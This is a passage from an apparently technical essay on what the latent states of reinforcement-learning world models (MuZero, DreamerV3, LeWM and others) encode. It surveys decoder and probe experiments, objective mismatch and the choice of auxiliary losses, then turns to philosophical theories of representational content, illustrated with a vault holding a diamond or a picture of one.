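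De Vries and colleagues also plotted the encoder's output at each step of a successful run, along with the latent states that the dynamics network produced from the first step alone. The dynamics network's latent states occupied a completely different region from the encoder's, although the two paths should coincide if both networks represent the car in the same way. They saw this mismatch repeatedly across experiments. It can occur because MuZero's loss has no term comparing the two networks' outputs.

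The agents could still plan despite the gap. In another test, they received the true state only at intervals and acted on their own predicted latent states in between. All of them solved MountainCar when they received the true state every ten steps, although their models were unrolled for only three steps during training. The dynamics network's latent states therefore contained what the agents needed, even though they were far from the encoder's.

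De Vries and colleagues tried two additions to the loss to close the gap, self-prediction and a decoder. Both sped up learning on MountainCar without changing the final performance. One agent with self-prediction still solved the task when it received the true state only every 200 steps, though this was a single run. On Cart Pole, which plain MuZero solved about three-quarters of the time, neither addition consistently helped.

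### Decoded boards and screens

Hamrick and colleagues had already tried a decoder on five of their tasks. Performance hardly changed, though rapid learning began sooner on every task except Humanoid, where a simulated body has to stand up. The decoder mattered most in Acrobot, for a version of MuZero that used search to produce training targets but not to choose actions. This version earned reward only when it had a decoder. Hamrick and colleagues infer that reconstruction makes the model more accurate, even though full MuZero can usually do without it.

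Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used decoders to see what the latent states contain. They trained agents with a decoder, and others without one for comparison, on five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (where the aim is to get five stones in a row), and the Atari games *Breakout*, *Ms. Pacman* and *Pong*.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
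| Go (9 × 9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| *Breakout* | Average score | 358.9 | 383.2 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | Average score | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| *Pong* | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The table gives little reason to think that the decoder makes MuZero stronger or weaker. An Elo lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about five games in eight, but Guei and colleagues also trained Go agents with eight combinations of weights for the decoder and for self-prediction, and the agents' ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear pattern.

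In Go and Gomoku, the decoder placed stones correctly for positions like those the agents reached late in training. It blurred or misplaced some stones in positions from the agents' earliest games, which the trained agents no longer reached. The Atari images had roughly correct outlines but lacked details. The ghosts in *Ms. Pacman* were blurred, and the ball was missing from *Breakout*.

A decoded image can misleadingly omit information that the latent state contains. The decoder did not draw the ball in *Breakout*, but the latent state almost certainly contained the ball's position, because the policy network receives only the latent state and the agent could hardly have averaged 359 points without responding to the ball. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the reconstruction error, and training therefore did little to make the decoder draw it.

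Guei and colleagues then decoded the latent states that the dynamics network produced after 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined actions. In the board games, the images stayed clear for the first few moves and were blurred after 20. In Atari, they deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects such as the paddle, ball and ghosts. Over whole games, the decoded boards followed the real ones closely even when the dynamics network ran from the first move. The decoded Atari screens followed the real ones closely only when the network ran for five steps, the number used in training.

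Guei and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to the visual complexity of Atari, but the games also differ in other ways. Almost any stone in Go can affect the result, whereas much of an Atari screen has no effect on the score. The Atari agents were also trained with a decoder loss weighted 25 times as heavily and an additional self-prediction term.

Decoding the latent states in a Gomoku search tree produced clear boards for legal positions and blurred boards for those that followed an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model continued to predict a win for Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

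Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength despite these errors to the search averaging many predictions. If an action has true value $\mu$ and its predictions have a mean error of $\Delta$, the search estimates its value as $\mu + \Delta$. When overestimates and underestimates cancel, $\Delta$ is small even if the individual errors are large. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions were much more accurate than single predictions. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference because most errors were in the same direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

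Averaging cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pacman* fell once the search reached thousands of passes. Guei and colleagues suspect that errors build up in deep searches. A larger search is also more likely to find a path whose value the model overestimates.

### What a decoder trained with the agent can show

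All of these images come from agents that trained together with a decoder. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d\, L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c\, L_{\text{self-prediction}}$$

Training on the decoder's errors therefore also changed the encoder and the dynamics network, and could have caused the latent states to encode the stones or the outlines of objects.

Guei and colleagues' tests with different weights support this reading. In *Breakout*, the decoded images were mostly wrong when $\lambda_d$ was 15 or less and much better when it was 25 or more. Setting $\lambda_c$ to 1 made them markedly clearer than setting it to 0. The self-prediction term does not act on the decoder, so this improvement must have started with a change in the latent states.

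The experiment shows that MuZero's latent states can contain most of a Go board without any loss of playing strength, but it leaves open whether a purely value-trained latent state contains the board. To find out, researchers would have to train MuZero as usual, freeze it, and then train a second network, called a probe, to predict the stones from the latent states.

Even if a probe could recover the stones from the encoder's output, training might not be the reason, because an encoder with random weights also preserves some of its input. Researchers would have to run the same probe on an untrained encoder and compare the results. They would also have to test the dynamics network's latent states separately, since these may lie in a different region of the latent space.

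Few stones in Go are irrelevant, so a better test would use a fact that the agent observes but that does not affect its reward, such as whether the vault holds a diamond or a picture.

### The comparison with Othello

The best-known probes of a board game were applied to a different kind of network from MuZero. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two sequence models, built like small language models, to predict the next move in Othello from only the list of earlier moves. They trained one on championship games between people and the other on games of random legal moves. They then froze the networks and trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

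The table gives the lowest error rates found in any layer. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Illegal moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% | 5.17% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% | 0.01% |

Probes of the untrained network did much better than constant guessing because even a random network preserves some information about the moves. Probes of a trained network therefore need to be compared with this baseline. Training on either set of games reduced the nonlinear probe's error much further.

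The championship network had the poorer board representation, and some commentators draw a general lesson from this. An agent that plays to win needs only the facts that affect its choice of move, so it could play perfectly with a very poor model of the board. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first turn, an agent could play perfectly by pressing it, without knowing anything else about the game. This matches the earlier results on merged states, where an encoder that only has to preserve the best action may discard almost everything else.

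The argument may be sound, but the Othello results hardly test it, because the difference in training data could explain the whole difference in error. The championship network trained on roughly 112,000 games and the other network on 20 million, almost 180 times as many. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports similarly unequal datasets of 132,588 and 23,796,010 games.

Neither network learned to win. The championship network learned to predict strong players' moves, which depend on both the rules and strategy, so knowing the entire board helps. A fair test would compare a network that predicts moves with one that predicts results, using the same number of games for each. Even a network that could discard most of the board might not do so, because training usually stops long before the network reaches the best possible policy.

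Li and colleagues also tested whether the networks use the information the probes found. They altered a network's internal activity until the probe reported one square as the opposite colour, then let the network predict the next move. They had to repeat the change in each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is stronger evidence that the networks use this information than the probe alone could give.

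### Good probe scores and poor predictions

Since then, researchers have applied frozen probes to world models that control simulated bodies. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three that are trained differently. DreamerV3 uses reconstruction and reward. TD-MPC2 uses reward but no reconstruction, which makes it the closest of the three to MuZero. LeWM uses only self-prediction. They trained each model on three simple tasks (Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher).

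The probes recovered positions well. In most conditions, their error was 0 to 7 per cent of that of a control probe trained on shuffled data. For velocities it was 3 to 22 per cent, and consistently larger when the model learned from images instead of the true state. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the model has to infer velocity from several.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also measured how well the latent states that the dynamics model predicted matched those that the encoder later produced from the real observations. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though the match was very poor after only a few steps. In CartPole, the movements predicted by models trained on images diverged from the real ones within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the three solves its task by modelling the environment's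 dynamics faithfully.

Their definition requires a faithful model to preserve the entire state of the environment, so any encoder that merges states fails it. Their measurements also used sequences of random actions, which a trained agent would seldom choose, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's errors are largest for unlikely actions. They decoded the predicted movements with probes trained on the encoder's output. If the predicted latent states lie in a different region from that output, as in MountainCar, some of the apparent error may come from the probe.

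A controlled experiment avoids these doubts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the learned model of CartPole with the true simulator, so that a probe could read the state perfectly, and then added noise to the simulator's transitions. The planner's reward fell as the noise increased, but the probe's score stayed perfect. A probe reads one latent state at a time, so it can't detect when the model predicts the wrong next state.

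Probe scores were also uninformative about planning in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), which compared four versions of LeWM on PushT, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into position. In all four, a linear probe explained 89 or 90 per cent of the variation in the physical state, but success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced LeWM, reports a similar result on a navigation task called TwoRoom, where LeWM matched or beat a rival model on every probe but planned less well. The paper suggests that the dynamics or the planning procedure may be responsible.

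Good probe scores would be equally weak support for a utility on latent states, since planning applies it to predicted ones.

### Plans in agents without a world model

He et al. speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to compute values and policies, rather than by simulating the future accurately. Some model-free agents seem to plan in a similar way. These agents learn a policy and values directly from reward, with no component that has to predict what an action leads to.

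Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban. The agent uses DRC, a type of recurrent network that processes each observation several times before acting. The researchers trained probes to find concepts that a plan would need and followed how plans developed inside the network. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour accordingly, which showed that the plans affected what it did. This planning appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

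*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains much of how a DRC agent plans in Sokoban. It identifies how the network represents its future states and actions, and which parts of the network extend a plan from one step to the next.

These results weaken the idea that a network trained on reward represents only reward. They also apply fairly directly to MuZero, because Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC as the dynamics network of their Sokoban agent. Repeating Bush and colleagues' interventions on that agent could test whether changing a box's predicted position in the latent state changes the move that the search selects. But reward in Sokoban depends on where the boxes end up, so an agent has to keep track of them to score well. We therefore cannot tell from plans about boxes whether the network also represents facts that do not affect its reward.

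## Objective mismatch and the dispute over reconstruction

Designers usually train a world model to predict accurately, but the agent uses it to find actions that earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The mismatch is a central argument for models like MuZero's. The opposing argument is that reward and value alone give a network too little to learn from. Many designers therefore add another loss, and their choice of loss determines which information the latent state has to keep.

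### Accurate models that control badly

The standard method alternates between two problems. It chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, and it chooses the actions that earn the most reward in the resulting model:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} r(s_k, a_k)$$

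The first sum is the log-likelihood of the data, and the reward does not appear in it. A perfect model would leave no conflict between the two problems, but a nearly perfect one may. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the damage. If the agent keeps the policy that collected the data, its return in the model, $\hat J$, and its return in the environment, $J$, satisfy

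$$\lvert \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\rvert \;\leq\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment, the error that maximum likelihood reduces. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 12.7, which guarantees nothing because two returns can't differ by more than 10 here. To guarantee an error of at most 1, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00006. The full bound has a second term that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and the policy has to move away for the agent to improve.

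Lambert and colleagues measured the relation between likelihood and reward on two simulated tasks, using 1,000 models of Cartpole and 2,400 of Half Cheetah (a running body with two legs). They compared each model's log-likelihood on test data with the average reward a planner earned with it over ten trials. On data from expert runs, planners tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher likelihood. The trend weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and disappeared on data spread across all of it.

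Part of this result comes from where Lambert and colleagues measured accuracy. A planner visits only a small part of the state space, so errors elsewhere lower the likelihood without lowering the reward. The experiment therefore shows that average likelihood is a poor way to choose between models, but not that accuracy is useless in the states the planner visits. When they measured likelihood along whole trajectories instead of on shuffled transitions, its correlation with reward rose slightly.

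In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues tested whether a model can predict data from the agent's own runs accurately and still control badly. They started with a Cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood of that data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for a bad model, the result shows that such models exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

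As a remedy, they also tried giving more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. They advise against weighting transitions by their reward instead, because the model would be accurate near the target but less accurate on the steps that lead there.

One of their smaller tests is relevant to changing an agent's goal. They took models from the standard Cartpole task, where the cart should stay in the centre, and tried to use the planner to move the cart to other positions. This worked near the centre, where most of the training data lay, but less well further away. A model that predicts every state variable can serve a new goal without retraining, but only in the states its training data cover.

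### Four families of solutions

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that propose a solution and sorted them into four families:

- Distribution correction adjusts for the difference between the data that the model or policy learned from and the situations it now faces. One method multiplies the reward of an imagined sequence by the ratio of its probability in the environment to its probability in the model. These ratios can become extreme. If each of ten transitions is twice as likely in the environment as in the model, the sequence gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and a few such sequences dominate the average.
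- Control as inference treats learning the model and improving the policy as a single problem of probabilistic inference, and derives both objectives from it.
- Value equivalence is the most common approach in the survey.
- Differentiable planning builds the planner into the network, so that training can adjust the model and the policy towards the same objective.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) make a related proposal in *Mismatched No More*, where they train the model and the policy together on a lower bound on the expected return. They point out that an agent can perform badly with an accurate model if it seeks out the few states where the model is wrong, and can perform well with an inaccurate model if its behavior never exposes the model's errors.

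The case against likelihood is not conclusive. Wei and colleagues note that learning from single transitions is optimal in theory if the agent also tracks its uncertainty about the model and accounts for it when acting. Doing this exactly usually takes too much computation. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) extends the idea of objective mismatch beyond world models to simulated people in robot training, which designers usually judge by how closely they resemble real people and not by how much the robot learns from them.

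### The cost of learning from reward and value alone

Training only on reward and value avoids using capacity on irrelevant detail, but it supplies much less information than reconstruction does. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, whereas the reward at each step is a single number and is often 0. MuZero's value and policy targets add more information, but they come partly from its own search, so they are poor early in training and change as the agent improves.

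*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) shows how much reconstruction can affect performance on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with sparse rewards. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined sequences, scored 14.5 per cent with its reconstruction loss and 3.2 per cent without it. The model without the loss still learned to predict reward and whether the episode continues, and it kept a weak form of self-prediction that is part of Dreamer's design. MuZero has other training targets, so this result does not measure how much MuZero would gain from a decoder.

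Value-only training also gives little reason to expect a model to transfer to new situations. In 2021, Ankesh Anand and colleagues trained MuZero with added self-supervised losses, which take their targets from the agent's own observations. These losses improved its play on new levels of familiar procedurally generated video games, but helped less consistently when a simulated robot arm faced new tasks.

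The choice of data matters too. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a model fitted closely to the agent's current behaviour is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

### What each added loss ties the latent state to

Designers have three main options for a further loss, which use different targets:

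| Added loss | Target | Error at each step | Can a constant latent state minimise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The current observation | $-\ln p(o_t \mid z_t)$ | No, because the decoder could produce only one image |
| Self-prediction | The encoder's own later output | $\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ | Yes, unless the designers prevent it |
| Inverse dynamics | The action between two latent states | $\lVert \hat a_t - a_t \rVert^2$ | No, if the agent's actions vary and leave visible traces |

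Dreamer's reconstruction loss is higher when the decoder assigns the real image a lower probability. If the decoder predicts each pixel with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the loss is the squared pixel error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Leaving out an object therefore increases the loss by an amount that depends on the object's size and contrast. Suppose a grey-scale image of 64 by 64 pixels contains a white ball of 3 by 3 pixels on black. Leaving out the ball adds 9 to the squared error, while getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.05 adds $4{,}096 \times 0.0025 = 10.24$. A network with limited capacity might therefore reduce the loss more by slightly improving the background than by keeping the ball, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

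A latent state that only has to reconstruct the current image may also lose information that the image doesn't show, such as an object that the agent saw a moment ago and will need later.

Self-prediction has no outside target. If the encoder drops a fact, the fact disappears from the target as well, and the prediction error does not increase. In the extreme case the encoder drops everything. Designers use several methods to prevent this:

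- A stop-gradient treats the target as fixed during each update, so training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Hauri and Zenke describe EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, and TD-MPC2 as using this kind of design. A constant latent state still has zero error, but training is less likely to arrive there. *LeWorldModel* notes that the theory behind this method is limited.
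- Data augmentation alters the images, for example by shifting them at random. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, say that EfficientZero and the TD-MPC agents depend on it to prevent collapse.
- A distribution penalty requires the latent states to be spread out. LeWM, the model in *LeWorldModel*, projects each batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If all latent states are equal, every projection is a single point and the penalty is large.
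- Redundancy reduction uses the correlations $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of the prediction and feature $j$ of the target, measured over a batch:

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum requires each predicted feature to vary with its target, and the second discourages different features from carrying the same information. If the features are constant, every correlation is 0 in practice, and the loss equals the number of features.

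The last two methods require the latent state to vary but do not specify which facts it should vary with. In practice, the latent state can keep much of the information about a scene. LeWM learns from images and actions, without reward. On PushT, nonlinear probes of its latent state predicted the agent's position, the block's position and the block's angle, each with a correlation of at least 0.99. A decoder trained separately for inspection could recover the scene from the 192 numbers in the latent state, although in a robot-arm task it lost details such as the gripper's angle.

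LeWM also seems less sensitive to colour than to position. Its prediction error rose significantly in all three test environments when an object suddenly jumped to another place. Sudden colour changes had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. The latent state might still contain the colour, since a probe can detect it from a small change in the state, but nothing in the loss requires this.

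In inverse dynamics, a network receives the latent states before and after a step and has to infer which action the agent took. The latent state therefore has to include the facts that actions change if they are needed to tell the actions apart. It can omit the weather, which no action affects, and many effects of the agent's own actions. For example, if the position of a robot's arm reveals how it moved, the latent state need not record what happened to the cup it knocked over. An encoder that receives past actions as input can avoid encoding even the facts that distinguish actions by copying the last action into the latent state.

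There is little evidence here that inverse dynamics helps when added to other losses. LeWM's designers compared their model with PLDM, an earlier self-predictive model with seven loss terms, including one for inverse dynamics. When they tuned PLDM's loss weights on PushT, the best setting they found gave inverse dynamics a weight of 0. This result covers one task and one combination of losses, so the term could still help elsewhere.

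### Models without decoders in 2026

The strongest argument for reconstruction used to be that agents without it performed worse on difficult tasks such as Crafter. Hauri and Zenke closed that gap with Dreamer-CDP, which replaces DreamerV3's decoder with a network that predicts the image encoder's next output. The error is measured by the angle between the predicted and actual outputs. A stop-gradient holds the target fixed, and a higher learning rate lets the predictor keep up with the changing encoder.

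The Crafter score gives most credit for new achievements. Raising the success rate for one achievement from 0 to 1 per cent of games increases the score more than raising another from 90 to 100 per cent. DreamerPro compares altered copies of each image, and MuDreamer learns to predict actions and values.

| Model | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5% |
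| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| Dreamer-CDP without prediction of the encoder's next output | 3.2 ± 1.2% |
| Dreamer-CDP without Dreamer's original self-prediction | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward errors reaching the latent state | 12.7 ± 1.6% |

Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 is not statistically significant, and its total reward was lower (9.8 against 11.7). The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier publications, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, the result shows that an agent can do about as well on this benchmark without reconstructing images.

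The last row is more relevant to what latent states contain. In that version, the reward head still learned to predict reward, but its errors no longer changed the rest of the model. The latent state still held enough information to reach about four-fifths of the full score. Self-prediction can therefore preserve much of the information relevant to reward without using reward to select it.

MuDreamer is the closest of these models to MuZero, and its low score suggests that predicting actions and values is not enough in Crafter. Hauri and Zenke attribute the low score to the weak signal from actions in this game. They also report that MuDreamer performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari and on standard tasks with simulated bodies, and better than Dreamer when the background was a natural scene. The best loss therefore depends partly on how much of the image is irrelevant.

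Morihira and colleagues tested the claim that reconstruction favours large backgrounds over small objects. Their agent, R2-Dreamer, applies redundancy reduction to the latent state and the encoder's output for the current image. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 tasks with a robot arm. They then made the important objects in five control tasks much smaller. In one, the target an arm had to reach was a third of its original size, and in another, the pole the agent had to balance was a twentieth of its original width. R2-Dreamer did substantially better than the other agents on these tasks.

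These results support the criticism of reconstruction, but mainly for small objects. On ordinary tasks, the clearest advantage of removing the decoder was speed. A training run took 4.4 hours with R2-Dreamer, 7.0 hours with a version of DreamerV3 in the same code, and 10.4 hours with DreamerPro. Morihira and colleagues also found that randomly shifting the image, a common protection against collapse, made R2-Dreamer considerably worse on the tasks with small objects, so it can destroy important details. They did not test moving backgrounds, where a decoder has the most irrelevant detail to reproduce.

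R2-Dreamer's loss, like reconstruction, compares the latent state with the present image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent, NE-Dreamer, to predict the encoder's next output from its history. NE-Dreamer earned substantially more reward than DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on four first-person 3D navigation tasks that require the agent to remember what it saw in other rooms. All agents had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps. Most of NE-Dreamer's advantage disappeared when the target was the encoder's current output instead of the next one.

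Bredis and colleagues froze the trained models and trained decoders on their latent states to see what the states contained. Images decoded from NE-Dreamer showed the important objects consistently over time. In images from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, such objects sometimes appeared at one step and faded at the next, although the scene had not changed. This is surprising for DreamerV3 because it had already been trained with a decoder. Bredis and colleagues selected the sequences as illustrations and did not give an error rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is. They also leave open whether their method would match reconstruction in tasks that depend on fine visual detail.

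### A case where a decoder helped

Only some of the recent evidence favours removing the decoder. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from LeWM's design and added a decoder whose errors also train the encoder. They wanted to improve a pretrained robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They froze the controller and trained a small policy to correct its actions, using sequences of latent states that the model predicted.

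On a set of long tasks with a simulated arm, the success rate rose from 52.0 per cent for the original controller to 71.2 per cent with the full method. A version without the decoder improved the policy less. According to Tang and colleagues, LeWM had instead been found to plan better without a decoder. They suggest that planning benefits from compact latent states, whereas a policy and its value estimates can use more detail.

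The way LeWM plans may also explain the difference. It encodes an image of the goal as $z_g$ and looks for actions that bring the last predicted latent state as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Every detail in the latent state counts towards this distance, including irrelevant ones. Suppose one coordinate records the position of a block and another the posture of the arm, and only the block matters. One plan leaves the block 0.1 from its target and the arm 1 away from its posture in the goal image, for a squared distance of $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$. Another leaves both 0.6 away, for a squared distance of 0.72. The planner chooses the second plan, although it leaves the block much further from the target. A learned policy or reward head can avoid this by giving the arm's posture no weight. A decoder that adds detail to the latent state could therefore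 harm this kind of planning and still help a policy.

Both systems already use something like a utility function on latent states. In LeWM, it is the distance to the encoded goal. Tang and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognise success from the latent state, using the last frames of expert demonstrations as positive examples and earlier frames as negative ones. The policy earned a reward of 1 whenever the detector's output for a predicted latent state passed a threshold. They also tried rewarding predicted progress towards the goal, but this worked less well. They suspect the progress predictor was unreliable in situations unlike the few expert demonstrations it had learned from.

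### Which facts each loss protects

The vault example shows how these losses treat a fact that does not affect the reward. State T has a diamond in the vault and state P has a picture of one, and both give the same rewards. Reconstructing the second camera's image penalises an encoder that merges them, but the size of the penalty depends on the training data. Let $D$ be the squared difference between that camera's images of T and P, and $\rho$ the share of diamonds among the agent's visits to T and P. If the encoder merges the two states, the best the decoder can do is output a weighted average of the images, which leaves an average error of

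$$\rho(1-\rho)\,D$$

With equal numbers of visits, the error is a quarter of $D$. But the agent earns slightly more by painting, so a well-trained agent seldom visits T. If $\rho$ falls to 0.01, the error falls to about 1 per cent of $D$. Reconstruction therefore preserves a visible fact in the latent state only to the extent that the training data contain both alternatives.

Inverse dynamics also separates T from P, provided that the encoder receives the second camera's images but not the past actions. From the empty vault, fetching leads to T and painting leads to P, so an encoder that merges T and P discards the information needed to predict the action. If fetching is represented as (1, 0) and painting as (0, 1), and both are equally common, the network's best prediction from the merged state is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Inverse dynamics gives no incentive to separate T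 from P if the agent always paints. The incentive would also be absent if someone else put the diamond or the picture there, because the agent's actions would then be unrelated to which one was present.

Self-prediction alone does not require the separation. If the encoder merges T and P, both actions lead from the empty vault to the same latent state, which the dynamics can predict perfectly. A penalty against collapse changes the calculation, but it does not have to protect the diamond. Suppose the latent state is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent fetches or paints with equal probability whenever the vault is empty. The second camera also sees a clock that alternates between two readings. The lowest possible self-prediction error depends on what the number records:

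| What the latent state records | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The clock's reading | 0 |
| Diamond (positive), picture (negative) or neither (0) | 0.09 |
| Whether the vault is empty | 0.99 |

Self-prediction favours whatever is easy to predict, regardless of its importance. The error is lowest for the clock, which is perfectly predictable. It is highest for whether the vault is empty, because the model can't predict when someone will remove the diamond or the picture will fall. Yet that is the only one of the three facts that the reward requires the latent state to distinguish.

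Adding a reward head prevents the latent state from recording only the clock, but it doesn't protect the diamond. That state could follow the clock and shift very slightly when the vault is empty. The clock would account for nearly all the variance, the self-prediction error would be close to 0, and the reward head could tell an empty vault from a full one. T and P would still share the same latent states at each clock reading. LeWM's probe results suggest that an encoder could separate them anyway, but these losses would be just as low if it did not.

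## What it takes for a latent state to refer to something

Suppose an encoder merges states T and P of the vault example, so that a diamond and a picture of one produce the same latent state, M. No function of M can distinguish the diamond from the picture, but this doesn't determine what M stands for. It might stand for a diamond, for a diamond or a picture, for a screen that shows a diamond, or for reward to come. If M stands for a diamond, it is wrong whenever the vault contains only a picture, but under the other three interpretations it is right in both cases.

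In philosophy, a state's content is what it stands for. Philosophers disagree about what determines content. They have mostly studied thoughts and brain states, but their theories are general enough to apply to the vault.

### Causes and correlations

Causal theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010). But if both diamonds and pictures of diamonds cause a latent state M, and M stands for everything that causes it, then M stands for "diamond or picture" and can never be wrong. This disjunction problem also affects ordinary thoughts. Someone who sees a fox at dusk and thinks it is a dog is mistaken, but the thought would be correct if it were about "a dog or a fox at dusk".

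Jerry Fodor's first answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1987, is asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause dog-thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause them if foxes stopped. M fails this test as a representation of diamonds. If diamonds no longer showed up on the first camera, pictures would still produce M, because the encoder responds to the image on the screen. Diamonds and pictures both produce M through that image, so Fodor's test favours reading M as "the screen shows a diamond".

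Causal theories also differ over the relation they require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require a causal link between individual things, Fodor requires a lawlike link between properties, and Fred Dretske requires the state to carry information. The choice matters for "reward to come" because a later reward can't cause M, though M can carry information about it.

Information of this kind is easy to come by. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) defines it as a difference in probability. A state $F$ carries correlational information about a condition $G$ if

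$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Suppose that in 110 steps the agent finds the vault empty 10 times, with a diamond 20 times and with a picture 80 times. M's occurrence then raises the probability of a diamond from 20/110, or about 0.18, to 20/100, or 0.2, so M carries information about diamonds even though no diamond is present four out of five times it occurs. M's occurrence also raises the probability that the screen shows a diamond from about 0.91 to 1. A theory of content has to identify which of these correlations determine what M refers to.

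Dretske picks them out by how the agent learned. In his account, reinforcement learning gives an internal state control over behaviour because the state indicates some condition, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that condition. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a dilemma for this account. If "indicates" means perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but the agent can't make a mistake until it leaves the environment it learned in, whereas real learners make mistakes all along. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes are possible, but too many conditions qualify. Buckner's example is a state that controls a bird's feeding movements and correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement learning responds only to how well each of these predicts reward, and they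 all predict it to some extent.

In the vault, even perfect correlation does not determine what M stands for. Suppose the agent trains before any paint is available, so that M correlates perfectly with a diamond, with a screen that shows one, and with reward. When the agent later paints its first picture, M is wrong if it stands for a diamond and right if it stands for the screen, and the training history supports both readings equally.

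### Functions and the distance problem

Teleological theories base content on function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a function in this sense is usually what natural selection or a similar process selected an item for. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating food can occur when there is none, which makes mistakes possible. The main objection, given in PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are too indeterminate to give a state one definite content. Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* argues that the details of Ruth Millikan's version answer this objection.

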